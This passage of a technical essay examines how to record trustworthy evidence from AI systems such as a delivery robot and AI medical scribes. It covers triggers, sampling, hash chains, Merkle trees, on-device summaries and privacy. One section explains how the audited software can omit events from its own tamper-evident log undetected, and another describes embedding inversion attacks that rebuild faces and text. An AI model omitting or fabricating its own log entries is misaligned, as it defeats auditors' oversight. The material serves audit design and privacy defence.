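Their members would have to pay for the recorders, so they have an interest in fewer recordings. Storage cost is a weak argument for recording less. If a city bus braked hard enough to save a 14-megabyte window 20 times a day, one camera would produce about 25 gigabytes in three months, which fits on a memory card. Wear is a better argument, because permanent memory survives only a limited number of writes. A proposed change to the heavy-vehicle rules addresses this sensibly. In vehicles that stop often, the recorder could keep data from certain triggers in temporary memory and copy them to permanent memory only if another trigger followed or somebody turned off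 the vehicle's master switch.

OICA and CLEPA are right that a recorder full of ordinary braking is hard to use, and that a false alarm may overwrite a real crash if there are only a few slots. But narrower triggers miss more events. If the recorder relies on the driving software to detect collisions, it saves no data from a collision the software misses. The independent trigger they mention as an option is therefore the most valuable part of their proposal.

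### Implanted defibrillators

Doctors have long experience with this trade-off from implanted defibrillators. An implanted defibrillator sits in a patient's chest and continuously senses the heart's electrical signal through a wire. Its software measures the time between beats, and often the shape of the signal, and gives a shock if it classifies the rhythm as dangerous. The device discards nearly all of the signal, but when the software detects a dangerous rhythm, the device saves the signal from around that moment until after the treatment. Doctors can download this recording, called an electrogram, and judge whether the patient needed the shock.

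Often the patient did not need the shock. James Daubert and colleagues (2008) studied 719 patients with defibrillators in a large American trial, MADIT II, and found that 83 of them (11.5%) had received at least one inappropriate shock. Such shocks made up 184 of the 590 shock episodes, nearly a third. In most of them the software had misread a fast rhythm that started in the upper part of the heart, and in about a fifth the device had sensed the signal wrongly. A doctor needs the signal itself to tell these causes apart, because a log entry reading "dangerous rhythm detected, shock delivered" would look the same whether the heart was in danger or a broken wire was producing electrical noise.

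The recordings are much less helpful when the device fails to act. During a dangerous rhythm, the signal can become so weak that the software misses many beats. The device then detects no episode, gives no shock and saves no electrogram. If the patient dies, the device's memory may show no sign that anything went wrong with the heart. Investigators of the clipped cane have the same problem, because a recorder triggered by the system's own decisions keeps good evidence of false alarms but poor evidence of missed detections.

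A related implant, the loop recorder, partly avoids this by giving the patient a trigger. Doctors use it to find the cause of unexplained fainting. It saves rhythms that its software flags as suspicious, but with many models a patient who has just come round can also press a button on a handheld unit to save the preceding minutes of signal. This can preserve the record of a faint that the software missed. A button on the delivery robot could work the same way, although a blind pedestrian would have to find it before the robot drove off.

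Continuous buffering uses power even when nothing triggers a save. On some implanted defibrillators, doctors can turn off storage of the signal from before an episode because the buffering shortens battery life, and replacing the battery requires an operation. The extra power use hardly matters for a robot that recharges every night.

### Keeping a random sample

Another way to address missed events is to save some windows at random. The robot cuts its video into 14-second clips and randomly keeps one in a hundred. Selection doesn't depend on the software detecting a problem, so an error it missed is as likely to be sampled as any other moment. Police face scanning has a similar gap, since it creates a record only when there is an alert.

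The chance of catching something depends on how many errors there are. Each error has a 99% chance of falling in a clip that the robot deletes. If *n* errors fall in *n* different clips, the chance that the robot deletes all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that it keeps at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1% if there is a single error, just under 10% if there are ten, 50% if there are 69, and 95% if there are 299. If reviewers check the whole sample and find no errors, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that there were fewer than 299 in total.

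If each robot makes one unnoticed error every hundred working days, a fleet of 1,000 robots makes ten a day and reaches 299 errors after a month. For the sample, each robot keeps six minutes of video a day, or 360 megabytes.

Somebody still has to find the errors in the clips. The fleet would produce 100 hours of sampled video every working day, too much for a few people to watch, so the operator would probably run a slower and more accurate detector over it and have people check the cases where the two detectors disagree. Any such review will miss some errors. If it recognises only 80% of those in the sample, the fleet would have to make 373 errors, rather than 299, for the operator to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

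A random sample can also show how common an error is, which a collection of triggered windows cannot. If reviewers find three missed canes in a 1% sample, the best estimate is 300 in the whole fleet, with a 95% range of about 60 to 880. The estimate becomes more precise as reviewers check more clips. The operator could also improve it by keeping more clips from places where errors do more harm, perhaps one in ten at road crossings, as long as the analysis gives each of those clips less weight.

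Sampling is a good way to monitor a fleet, but it is nearly useless for one injured person, because the chance that the robot kept the clip with this cane is 1%. Sampling also records people who had no part in any incident, which the event window was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing what to save afterwards

Engineers who run large websites have worked on this problem for years. One click can send a request through dozens of computers, and if the response is slow, the engineers want a trace, which is a detailed record of what each computer did. They can trace a random sample of requests, chosen as they arrive, but the sample will rarely include the one that went wrong. They can also collect every trace centrally and discard the ordinary ones later, but this takes a great deal of network traffic and processing.

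*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a third option, *retroactive sampling*. In its system, Hindsight, each computer writes its trace data into a fixed block of its own memory without sending it anywhere. Each request carries a short record, called a breadcrumb, of the computers it has passed through. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow answer, it fires a trigger with the request's number. A coordinating program then follows the breadcrumbs from computer to computer and has each one save its part of the trace before newer data overwrites it.

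Writing each piece of trace data added on the order of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and Hindsight handled gigabytes of data a second on each computer and millions of requests a second overall. Nearly all the overhead of tracing comes from moving and processing data, which Hindsight does only for the traces that somebody wants.

The trigger can come from a different machine than the one that holds the data, which is useful for robots. In the Tallinn collision, a bus braked sharply near a delivery robot. In such a case, the robot's own sensors might register nothing unusual, but the bus's would. If the bus could send a trigger to every robot within 50 metres, each would save its own sensor data from the crossing. The operators would need a shared message format and some protection against people who send false triggers to make robots record a street.

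Like any trigger, Hindsight works only if a program can detect the symptom and the signal arrives before the buffer overwrites the data. The pedestrian's phone call came an hour too late for a seven-second buffer, but a cheap drive can hold a whole day of compressed video, which is long enough for the call itself to be the trigger. The robot would then keep almost the same data as one with a 24-hour rolling log, and the two designs would differ only in what happens to the rest of the data.

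A long buffer also allows a trigger that doesn't depend on a phone call. When the robot returns to its charger, a larger detector that is too slow for driving could process the day's video and compare its results with those from the street. The robot would save a window wherever the results differed and delete everything else by morning. This might have caught the cane, if the compressed video still showed an object six pixels wide.

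## Keeping a hash of the input

An operator that wants no pictures stored on the robot, even until the evening, can have the robot log a hash of each frame and discard the picture. Security researchers like this arrangement because if a copy of the frame turns up later, anyone with the log can check that it matches what the camera delivered.

The log is also tiny. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for an hour of driving, or 108,000 frames, take up 3.5 megabytes. Compressed video of that hour takes up about a thousand times as much. But a hash is only useful for checking a copy of the input, and no copy exists in the case of the clipped cane.

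### Hashes, guesses and commitments

Cryptographers write the hash *h* of some data *x* as

*h* = H(*x*)

The usual choice for the cryptographic hash function H is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. The same frame always produces the same hash, and changing a single pixel produces an unrelated one. In practice, nobody can recover a frame from its hash, which protects the people in the frame. It is also infeasible in practice to find two inputs with the same hash, so an operator cannot prepare one frame with the cane and one without it and decide later which to present.

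The operator has to choose whether to hash the raw frame or the shrunken version. A processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions takes several milliseconds to hash a 6.2-megabyte raw frame, but only about a millisecond to hash the shrunken one. The shrunken frame is also better evidence, because it is what the model received.

A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Random noise in the sensor makes a camera frame practically impossible to guess, even for someone who knows exactly what the street looked like. Short data is different. Suppose a car park's camera reads number plates and logs a hash of each plate. If a plate has seven characters, each a letter or a digit, the number of possible plates is

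36⁷ ≈ 78 billion

A good graphics card computes billions of hashes a second, so someone could hash every possible plate in under a minute and find the ones in the log. Knowing the format reduces the number to try. Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters, which allows fewer than 1.2 billion combinations. Spain's data protection authority warns about the same problem with phone numbers, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*.

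The usual solution is a *commitment*, a hash of the data mixed with a secret random value *r*:

*C* = H(*r* ∥ *x*)

The symbol ∥ means joining the two pieces end to end. If *r* is 32 bytes long, an attacker who guesses the right plate must still find the right *r* among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. To prove later what the plate was, the operator reveals both *r* and the plate, and anyone can recompute *C*. Robots need this too if they log more than pictures. A hash does not keep data confidential if the data has few possible values (Beshane, 2026, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*), and a robot's list of detected objects may be as short as "one pedestrian".

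Commitments have two drawbacks. If the operator loses *r*, nobody can check the commitment. Commitments also hide a fault that plain hashes would reveal. Noise makes every frame from a working camera different, but a frozen camera sends the same picture repeatedly, which produces a run of identical hashes. Using a new *r* for each frame makes the commitments differ even when the picture is the same, so the frozen camera's log looks normal.

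### Chains and trees

Separate hashes do not stop an operator from deleting or replacing an entry. A *hash chain* links them by including the previous value in each new one:

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁ ∥ *C*ⱼ)

Here *C*ⱼ is the commitment to frame *j*, and the chain starts from a string of zeros. If someone later replaces frame 50,000, its value changes and so does every value after it, so an outsider who holds only the last value can detect the change. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves this for a similar chain by showing that anyone who built two different sequences with the same final value would have found two inputs with the same hash.

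Checking a single frame against the end of a chain is clumsy, because the auditor needs the commitments to all the later frames. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software puts the hour's 108,000 commitments in a row and hashes them in pairs:

parent = H(left ∥ right)

This gives 54,000 values, which the software pairs, hashing each pair into a new value. When a row has an odd number of values, the software repeats the last one. After 17 rounds there is a single value, the root.

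To prove that a frame belongs to the hour, the operator reveals the frame, its *r*, and one neighbouring hash from each of the 17 rounds, which adds up to 544 bytes of hashes. The auditor computes the frame's commitment, combines it with the first neighbour, combines the result with the second, and so on through the seventeenth. If the final value equals the root, the frame belongs to the hour. The auditor learns nothing about the other 107,999 frames.

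Someone other than the operator should hold the root, which takes only 32 bytes of storage per robot per hour. An operator that holds the only root can change a frame and build a new tree. The robot should also send the root out soon, since the operator can still rewrite any data that an outside root does not yet cover. An outside copy shows whether a file produced in court matches the one the machine recorded, which helps in disputes over custody of data, such as the one after a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida.

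The outside copy could be on a pedestrian's phone. Beshane's system gives its user a signed receipt for each record, which the user can later use to challenge the operator to produce the record. Similarly, a robot could broadcast a signed copy of its latest chain value over Bluetooth, and a phone with a suitable app could save it. Anyone with that copy could then detect whether the operator had replaced the log up to that point.

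### Where copies survive

A raw frame contains about 50 million bits and a hash contains 256, so an enormous number of possible pictures share each hash. Even unlimited computing power could not identify which of them the camera captured, so a hash is useful only if the original data survives somewhere else.

Keeping only a hash often works for messages. If a filter blocks an email and keeps only its hash, the sender still has an exact copy and can use it to prove what the filter received. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent sends documents for a firm. The mail gateway hashes each attachment it delivers, so an auditor can match a delivery to the agent's log without reading the document.

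Nobody else has a copy of the images the robot's camera captured. A bystander may have filmed the collision, but the lens, angle and noise would differ, so the video's hash would not match the robot's. Neither would the hash of a careful reconstruction of the scene. Even compressing the robot's own frame changes its hash, so an operator that keeps compressed video should hash both that video and the model's input.

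The remaining option is to keep the frames encrypted under many separate keys, as a robot with a rolling log could do for its video. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does this for software agents, keeping hashes in the log and encrypting the content of each event under a different key. If the encrypted store is lost, the log still proves that something existed, but nobody can recover it. A robot would have to store the whole stream again, although the hashes would prove that nobody had edited it.

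The pedestrian's investigator could still have learned a little from a log of hashes without any frames. Thirty new entries a second at three o'clock would suggest that the camera was running, and a gap would point to a fault. But the log would not show whether the cause was glare, a laser, a missed detection or a bad plan.

### Perceptual hashes

A *perceptual hash* gives similar pictures identical or nearby results (*Dataset Collections*, 2026), so it might seem a better way to compare the robot's frames with other video.

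*MONET* (2026) used a perceptual hash to find duplicates in a large collection of images. The software converts each image to grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and measures its patterns of light and dark with a cosine transform. It keeps the 64 coarsest measurements and stores one bit for each, recording whether it is above or below the median. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. At a distance of two, the matches were copies that differed only in compression or tiny details. At larger distances, unrelated images with a similar layout began to match.

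An auditor could use such a hash to check that compressed video shows roughly the same street as the discarded frames. It would probably not work for a bystander's video. *MONET* found that crops and colour shifts disrupt the hash. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of a collection of scanned documents, found that even two scans of the same page often get different perceptual hashes. Video from a phone across the street would differ from the discarded frames far more than two scans of a page differ from each other.

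A perceptual hash is also much weaker evidence than a cryptographic hash, because it can miss changes to the image. When a frame is shrunk to 32 pixels across, each pixel spans the width of 60 original pixels, so a cane six pixels wide fills only a tenth of a pixel's width. Someone could erase the cane from the picture and the hash would probably stay the same.

They are also open to deliberate attack. A change too small to see can stop a picture from matching its stored hash, as *Double Down on Defense* (2026) explains. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) cites work on forcing different pictures to match, and on inversion attacks, which try to rebuild a picture from its hash. Mixing in a secret random value would normally help against inversion, but here it would destroy the similarity the method depends on.

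### Whether a hash is personal data

If a hash counted as anonymous, an operator in Europe could keep it indefinitely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this issue in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026). The guidelines concern shared databases that often contain hashes and whose entries are practically impossible to delete.

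According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the EDPB guidelines treat a hash of personal data as personal data, even with a secret random value mixed in. A plain hash is generally not confidential enough for a public blockchain. With a commitment scheme that hides the data perfectly, nobody can connect what remains to a person once the operator deletes both the data and the secret value.

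Strictly speaking, the commitment H(*r* ∥ *x*) does not hide data perfectly. A computer with unlimited power could try every *r* for each number plate and rule out some of the plates. A Pedersen commitment does meet the standard. It uses modular arithmetic and two public numbers, *g* and *k*:

*C* = *g*ᵐ*k*ʳ

Here *m* is the data, or a hash of it. For every possible *m* there is some *r* that gives the same *C*, so *C* alone reveals nothing about *m*. However, a large quantum computer could let a dishonest operator open the commitment to different data. The ordinary commitment seems good enough for a robot, since no real computer can try 2²⁵⁶ values.

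Deleting the frame and *r* makes the commitment harmless to the people in the picture, but the commitment can then no longer prove what the frame showed. While an encrypted copy exists, the operator should assume that the commitment is personal data.

The roots may not be personal data for an outside body that holds nothing else. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a sender has replaced names with codes, whether the data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation follow this approach, so the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). An accident agency with a 32-byte root and no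 access to the frames has a good argument that it holds no personal data.

The rule is not fully settled. The European Commission proposed adding a version of it to the EU's main privacy law, but governments reportedly dropped the change from their compromise text, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### What recent systems cost

Few systems protect their logs in this way. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed approaches to recording AI agents and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Judging by several recent designs, the added processing time is too small to justify leaving logs unprotected.

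Kao's design gives every event a record of the same size, so that the length of an entry does not reveal whether it concerns, say, a scan or a short note. Each record has a fixed number of fields, with eight to twelve usually enough in Kao's experience. The software hashes each field and signs the set. A prototype took 28.4 microseconds per event on one processor core, in tests with artificial data. (Kao's employer has applied for patents on parts of the system.)

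For the robot, the fields could hold hashes of the frame, the list of objects, the planner's choice and the software version. The software hash may be the most useful because the operator normally still has the old software after the frame is gone, so an investigator can check that a replay uses the version recorded in the robot's log. This would help link behaviour to version, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun want.

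Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain with Merkle trees of 100 events each. It links each tree's root *M* to the previous result, so that a missing batch shows up:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ∥ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It then publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain. For each event, the full system took about 48 microseconds at the median and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions and counted how often the verifier detected the changes.

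| Change to the log | Chain only | Chain and trees | Roots also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different logs to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. An outside copy of the root hash matters most when the operator is a party to the dispute, because the operator can keep two logs, each internally consistent, and only the outside copy shows which came first.

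Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At one root per 100 frames, a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would spend nearly $25,000 a day even on the secondary network. Publishing one root per robot per hour would reduce that to $23 a day. Preparing and signing a root took up to about 30 milliseconds, almost the whole time between two frames, so the robot should do it in the background.

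Entries that are still in temporary memory disappear if the power fails. Beshane measured how much preventing this slows recording on a laptop-class processor. With four programs writing at once, a signed record took 0.14 milliseconds if the system left it in temporary memory, and 16 milliseconds if it waited for the drive to confirm storage. The drive could confirm only about 240 records a second, which is plenty for one camera at thirty frames a second but too few for twelve cameras, which produce 360. The robot could stay within that limit by putting all twelve cameras' hashes into one record.

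Nitro, a logging system for Linux computers, defends against an intruder who takes over the machine and edits the log to hide the break-in. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nitro immediately authenticates each entry with a secret key, then overwrites the key with a new one. The intruder finds only the newest key, which cannot be used to forge older entries. The auditor knows the first key and can recompute the rest.

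A logger that is too slow can lose most of the evidence without anyone tampering with it. Under heavy load, the secure logger QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, while the newer Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Nitro also ran 10 to 25 times more efficiently than existing systems in stress tests.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

All these methods protect entries the software has already written, but they cannot show that it wrote an entry for everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, and Beshane warns that whoever signs the records can suppress some before sealing the batch.

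Zhao proves that this limit is unavoidable when the audited party writes the only record. In one version of the cane afternoon, the robot meets nobody between 2:58 and 3:02. In another, it hits the cane, and the software leaves the collision out of its event log. The two logs are identical, so every signature and hash checks out in both cases. An auditor who sees only the log cannot tell which version happened, even with a stronger hash.

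An experiment that Zhao cites shows the same problem in practice. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of the software that runs an AI agent. The software's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Missing records are easier to notice with a camera than with an agent, because frames arrive at a steady rate. If the robot numbers its frames at 30 per second, four missing minutes leave a gap of 7,200. But an operator can fill that gap with invented hashes. Once a frame no longer exists, nobody can tell its hash from the hash of random numbers, so even a log with an entry for every frame could be invented.

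Zhao's remedy is a second record that the audited party does not write, such as the log of a gateway that every action must pass through. On a robot, the nearest equivalent would be a camera module with its own frame counter and a signing key that the robot's main software cannot read. The module would sign each frame's hash and number before passing the frame on. The operator could not then invent frames or drop them unnoticed unless it tampered with the module or put something in front of the lens.

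The module would cover the robot's input but not its decisions, which the main software still logs itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a computer is running, to show that the program feeding the recorder is an unmodified, published version. To keep a decision out of the log, an operator would then have to defeat the hardware or bypass the attested program.

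## Keeping a summary made on the device

A list of the objects the robot's software detected would show whether it detected the cane, which a log of hashes would not. Such a list is an *on-device summary*, a reduced description of the input. Many device makers and privacy engineers would store only the summary, so the record would contain what the system concluded but not the picture it used.

Their first argument is that the list takes little storage. If the robot tracks 20 objects and saves the list ten times a second, at 40 bytes per object, it would record 29 megabytes an hour. That is less than a hundredth the size of the compressed video, and a one-terabyte drive would hold over nine years of ten-hour days. The robot already produces the list for its planner, so recording it only means copying it. A thief who took the drive would learn that somebody walked past at three o'clock, but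 not who.

The list is also direct evidence of how the system interpreted its input. An investigator who has only a video must replay it through the software and trust that the software behaves as it did on the day. If the list for three o'clock includes a cane half a metre from the wheel, the detector worked and the investigator can turn to the planner. If it includes a pedestrian but no cane, the planner received no information about the cane.

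### Lists, vectors, counts and text

The 40 bytes could hold a tracking number, the type of object, a confidence score, and eight numbers for position, size and speed. Carmakers already have a standard for data of this kind, which a car's sensors send to the software that combines their readings. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO 23150*, it covers each object's position, orientation, movement and type, and leaves out raw data. It also includes an estimate of the error in these values. A robot's log should do the same, because a record that puts a cane half a metre from the wheel, give or take five centimetres, is much better evidence than one that puts it anywhere within a metre.

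A *feature vector* is a sequence of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a picture, a face or a sentence. Similar inputs produce similar vectors. A vector of 512 four-byte numbers takes up two kilobytes, so recording ten a second uses 74 megabytes an hour. Nobody can read a vector directly, but an investigator could rebuild the scene with low sun, compute its vector with the same software and measure how close it is to the recorded one. A cryptographic hash doesn't allow that comparison. The vector may also carry traces of an object that never reached the list.

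Running counts are the smallest kind of summary. The robot might record that between 3:00 and 3:10 it detected 41 pedestrians and two canes, and that 300 frames were almost entirely white. The white frames would suggest glare, but the count wouldn't show whether it occurred at the moment of the collision.

The fourth kind is text, such as "pedestrian with cane passes on the left", written by a model that describes images. A court can read it without an expert. However, unlike an object list with confidence scores, a fluent sentence does not show which details are uncertain.

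### Why a summary repeats the model's mistakes

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from the summary's list. The summary is therefore least reliable in the cases an investigator most needs to check. An empty list could mean that the pavement was empty, the picture was washed out, a laser interfered with the camera, or the detector missed someone, and the list alone doesn't show which.

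A better program cannot repair the list afterwards. Let *X* be what the investigator wants to know about the street, *Y* the camera frame, and *Z* a summary computed from the frame alone. They form a chain:

*X* → *Y* → *Z*

The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

Processing the frame cannot add information about the street that the frame lacked. Likewise, anything a larger model computes from the summary next year cannot contain more information about the street than the summary does.

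Suppose an investigator reviews many scenes, half of which contain a cane. A clear frame always shows the cane, while the detector lists nine canes out of ten and never lists one that isn't there. The frame then gives one bit of information about whether a cane was there, and the list gives 0.76 bits on average. A list that includes a cane is always right, so all of the loss comes from lists without one. In those cases there is still a 9% chance that a cane was there, and further analysis of the list can't change that figure.

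The inequality allows a summary to keep everything important. A record of the robot's speed, for example, may keep everything needed to decide whether it was speeding, but the designer has to know the question in advance. The inequality also does not limit evidence from sources other than the robot's frame, such as a witness or a bystander's video.

The recorder for automated vehicles avoids much of the problem by saving images from around a trigger as well as detected objects. The European Commission and three governments proposed wording on detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). Supporters of summaries have three replies that need less data than the recorder saves.

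### Second detectors, faint candidates and image crops

One response is to run a second detector of a different design and log what each one finds. If the first misses 10% of canes, the second misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 2%. If they fail for the same reasons, together they could miss as many as 10%.

Different designs make different mistakes. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) compared two programs that remove private information from text on a shared screen. Their program, which uses fixed rules, caught 83% of identity and card numbers broken up with spaces, while Microsoft's Presidio caught 18%. In a separate test on names, Presidio caught 73% and theirs caught 49%.

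A second program helps much less when both programs depend on the same faulty source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. In simulated consultations, an interpreter made ten mistakes in passing on the patient's words. Both scribes repeated eight of them in their notes, and one scribe also repeated the other two.

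Adding a different sensor can help more than running a second program on the same data. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe with video as well as sound while simulated patients went through their medicines. Omissions fell from 358 to 10 and accuracy rose from 81% to 98%, presumably because the camera could pick up labels that nobody read aloud. For the delivery robot, an ultrasonic sensor near the wheel would be a better check than a second program analyzing the same washed-out frame.

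The robot could also save the candidates its detector rejects. A typical detector proposes many candidate objects, scores each one, and discards those below a threshold such as 0.5. The robot could log everything down to 0.05. An entry reading "cane, 0.12" at three o'clock would show that the detector had picked up something and the threshold had removed it. Logging 200 candidates instead of 20 would increase the log to 290 megabytes an hour, which is still a twelfth the size of the compressed video.

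After an accident, it is easy to read too much into a faint candidate, because lamp posts and table legs may also score 0.12 as canes. The operator should therefore measure how often candidates with that score are real canes. If low sun has erased the cane from the picture, there may be no candidate.

The robot could also save a small piece of the picture around each object. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels takes roughly two kilobytes compressed, so saving one crop per object per second adds about 144 megabytes an hour. If the robot cuts the crops from the full frame, the cane is six pixels wide, compared with two in the model's input, and six pixels is enough for a person to check whether a doubtful candidate was a cane.

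Of the three additions, crops give the most useful evidence, but they may show faces, which brings back some of the privacy problem. The software also crops only the areas the detector picks out. A few random crops would occasionally catch an object the detector missed, though probably not the one in a particular complaint. A sensible compromise is to always log the faint candidates and crop only the uncertain ones.

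### Turning feature vectors back into faces and text

Feature vectors look like meaningless numbers, so an operator might treat them as anonymous, but attackers can often turn them back into something recognisable.

*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can reconstruct a face from a stolen face vector. The attacker cannot look inside the model that produced the vector, but can submit many public or artificial faces to it and train a second network to turn the resulting vectors back into faces. The attacker can then use this network to generate a complete face from the stolen vector and present that face to the same face recognition system or a different one. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) trains one such network for several kinds of face vector, so using an unusual model may give an operator little protection.

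A convincing reconstruction may still show the wrong person, so *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses a separate recognition model to compare it with the real face, and counts the attack as a success only if the two are similar enough. It also proposes a defence that averages each person's vectors, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes those directions. This suits the robot, because an investigator needs to know about the cane and not who was holding it, but the defence has no mathematical guarantee.

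Attackers can recover text too. A method called Vec2Text guesses a sentence, computes the guess's vector, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess, over and over. The usual defence adds random noise to every number in the vector. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the formula

noisy vector = clean vector + *λε*

where *ε* is random noise from a bell curve and *λ* sets its strength. The noise confuses Vec2Text because the attacker compares two noisy vectors, and the errors in both add up.

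Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, got round this by training a network to remove the noise, using only noisy vectors, and then running the guessing process on the cleaned vectors. The table gives their results for short passages and one widely used text model. Word overlap measures shared words in any order, and phrase overlap (the BLEU score) measures shared runs of words. Both range from 0 to 1.

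| Attack | Noise strength | Word overlap | Phrase overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | None | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy vectors | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| With noise removal | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| With noise removal | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Doubling the noise barely helped. The attack also worked on medical exam questions, with a word overlap of 0.77, but the overlap was only 0.33 on news articles, which were longer.

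*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. A method *M* that adds noise to an input satisfies it if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any possible output *z*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *z*]

Here ε is a number the operator chooses, separate from the noise in the earlier formula. If ε is 1, the recorded vector can shift the odds between two faces by a factor of at most 2.7. Bell-curve noise meets a slightly looser guarantee, which allows a small probability δ that this limit fails.

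The cost is severe for a single vector. Take one with 768 numbers, scaled to a length of one, so that two vectors are at most 2 apart. With ε at 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the standard formula for the noise strength gives

2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 9.7

The numbers in the vector are typically about 0.036, so the noise is nearly 270 times as large and the vector is useless to an investigator. Raising ε to 10 reduces the noise but lets the odds shift by a factor of 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.

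*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) lists methods that use other forms of noise, including one whose guarantee weakens as two inputs become less alike. That method needs less noise, but two people with very different faces may remain easy to tell apart. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes the same trade-off between protection and accuracy. It also considers an attacker with physical access to the device, which would include anyone who picks up a delivery robot.

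Counts are much easier to protect, because a person who meets one robot changes a count by only one. With ε at 1, the count needs random noise with an average size of one, which makes no practical difference if a fleet reports 5,000 canes a day. Protecting a pedestrian who meets five robots takes five times as much noise. Operators can publish noisy counts fairly safely, but they should encrypt feature vectors and delete them on a schedule, as they would video.

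### AI medical scribes

Hospitals and clinics already use AI on a large scale to make summaries, which they keep while deleting the input. An AI scribe turns the conversation between doctor and patient into a transcript and then a note, which the doctor checks and signs. The clinic may then delete the audio.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied one AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and examined 356 of them for errors. They found omissions in 18% of the examined notes, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a scan the doctor had discussed.

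The doctors judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, rather than against a recording. They could easily have missed a detail that both they and the scribe had left out, so 18% is probably too low for omissions. The doctors were also volunteers, and the software is now more than two years old.

Other studies find the same kinds of error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, all of which omitted material. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports on a study by Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of them, and judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect care. If these inventions were spread randomly, about a quarter of all 20-sentence notes would contain at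 least one.

Some errors are almost impossible to find without the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace. The note recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint. That sentence is clear and medically plausible, so a later reader would have no reason to doubt it.

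The doctor is supposed to catch such errors before signing the note. A doctor who was in the room is well placed to do this, because they can check the note against their own memory of the conversation. But Taylor and colleagues found that doctors had left 143 of 960 notes (15%) completely unedited, though some of these may have been correct as written. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that hard-to-detect mistakes may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. The robot's object lists don't get even this check, since nobody reads them on the day they are made.

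Official guidance generally favours deletion. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026) says a clinic could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. If a patient asks for a copy of their data, the clinic must pause deletion. *PIPA and AI scribes*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, tells private clinics not to keep voice recordings after transcription without a clear and reasonable purpose. If they use information to make a decision about a patient, they must keep it for at least a year.

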